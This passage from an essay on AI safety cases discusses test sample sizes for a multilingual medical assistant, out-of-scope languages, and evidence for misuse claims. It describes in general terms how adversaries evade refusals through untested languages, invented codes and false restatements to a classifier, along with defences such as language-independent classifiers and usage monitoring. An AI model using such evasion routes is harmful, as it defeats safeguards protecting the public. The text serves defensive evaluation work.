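To support the limit of 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the developer therefore needs 1,000 conversations without a serious error in each language. For the overall limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000 such conversations, sampled in proportion to traffic. If half the traffic is English and the other eleven languages share the rest fairly evenly, 1,500 conversations in English and 1,000 in each other language would be enough for both limits, a total of 12,500. Grading them at ten minutes each would take about 2,100 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Any serious errors would increase the number required.

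The claim can become false without any change to the model. Say the error rate is 2.5 per 1,000 in Hindi and 0.5 per 1,000 in the other eleven languages. With Hindi at 10% of traffic, the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.7$$

per 1,000. If the assistant becomes popular in India and Hindi reaches 30%, the average rises to 1.1 and exceeds the limit. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring traffic, much as a robotaxi company has to notice if its city is getting more snow.

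Neither claim covers the patient who writes in Amharic, because she is using the assistant in an ordinary way but in a language that the ordinary-use claim leaves out. Meta's clause putting unsupported languages out of scope for Llama 4 leaves out users like her too. A developer in this position should at least tell her, in Amharic, that it hasn't tested the assistant's medical answers in her language. If many patients write in Amharic, it should test those answers.

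The misuse claim isn't limited to the twelve languages, because an adversary has no reason to keep to them. Its evidence should include the highest success rate that testers achieved, how long they spent, and which languages, codes and input channels they tried. The developer should also decide beforehand who will judge whether instructions obtained from the model would work, or every apparent success will be disputed. If a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards, that doesn't refute this claim, but the threat model may have been too narrow.

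Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork that does little for safety. Agreeing in advance on what would refute each claim offers some protection, because outsiders then have specific evidence to look for.

### When testing can never be complete

Nobody can test the misuse claim exhaustively. There are thousands of languages and no limit to the codes that users can invent, and one successful misuse in any of them would make the claim false. Even a very large test only shows that the testers didn't find a way to misuse the system. Critics could fairly ask why a developer should make a claim that no test can establish.

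The developer can start by sampling languages outside the declared scope. Suppose a model has learned 200 languages and its developer declares 12. If the developer tests 48 of the other 188 at random and finds good protection in all of them, it can be 95% confident that no more than nine of the 188 are poorly protected. That would be much better evidence than most developers now publish, but nine languages would still give an adversary plenty of options. Random sampling is much better at revealing widespread weakness than at ruling out a single exception. To find more of the exceptions, the developer can first measure competence, which is easy to do with multiple-choice questions, and then test refusals in every language where the model knows enough to help someone cause harm. Sampling doesn't help much with invented codes, because no list of them exists.

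Safeguards that don't depend on language would be a better answer. A developer could have the model restate each request in plain English and have a separate classifier check the restatement. The model would then decode any encoded request for the classifier, which removes much of the mismatch between what the two can interpret. Adversaries would try to make the model restate requests falsely, so testers would still need to attack that step. Monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, such as one account sending dozens of near-identical requests in different scripts, also works without a list of languages. The claim that a safeguard is independent of language is at least easy to challenge, since one language with a much higher failure rate would refute it.

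Untested languages matter less if developers limit what a model can do or who can use it. If a model lacks the knowledge to make a particular weapon, it can't explain how in any language or code. In the earlier formula for useful harmful answers, removing the knowledge lowers $u$ in every language at once, while refusal training has to raise $r$ in each language separately. The Code of Practice lists filtering training data and restricting access to vetted users as examples of safety measures. But filtering can also remove knowledge that doctors and biology students need, and a model that can search the web may find the missing information again. Vetting keeps out many adversaries, but it also keeps out people who have good reasons to use the model and no institution to vouch for them.

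None of this proves the misuse claim, so the developer should probably make a more modest one. Manufacturers of burglar-resistant safes state how many minutes a safe withstands skilled people with specified tools, rather than promising that nobody will ever open it. A developer could report that ten skilled testers spent 1,000 hours on the assistant, in any language or channel they chose, and got no working instructions.

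The Code of Practice allows for the remaining doubt by requiring a safety margin that covers inadequate tests and people getting around the safeguards. It also requires the developer to tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Those conditions should include someone publishing a way around the safeguards that works in a language the developer did not test.
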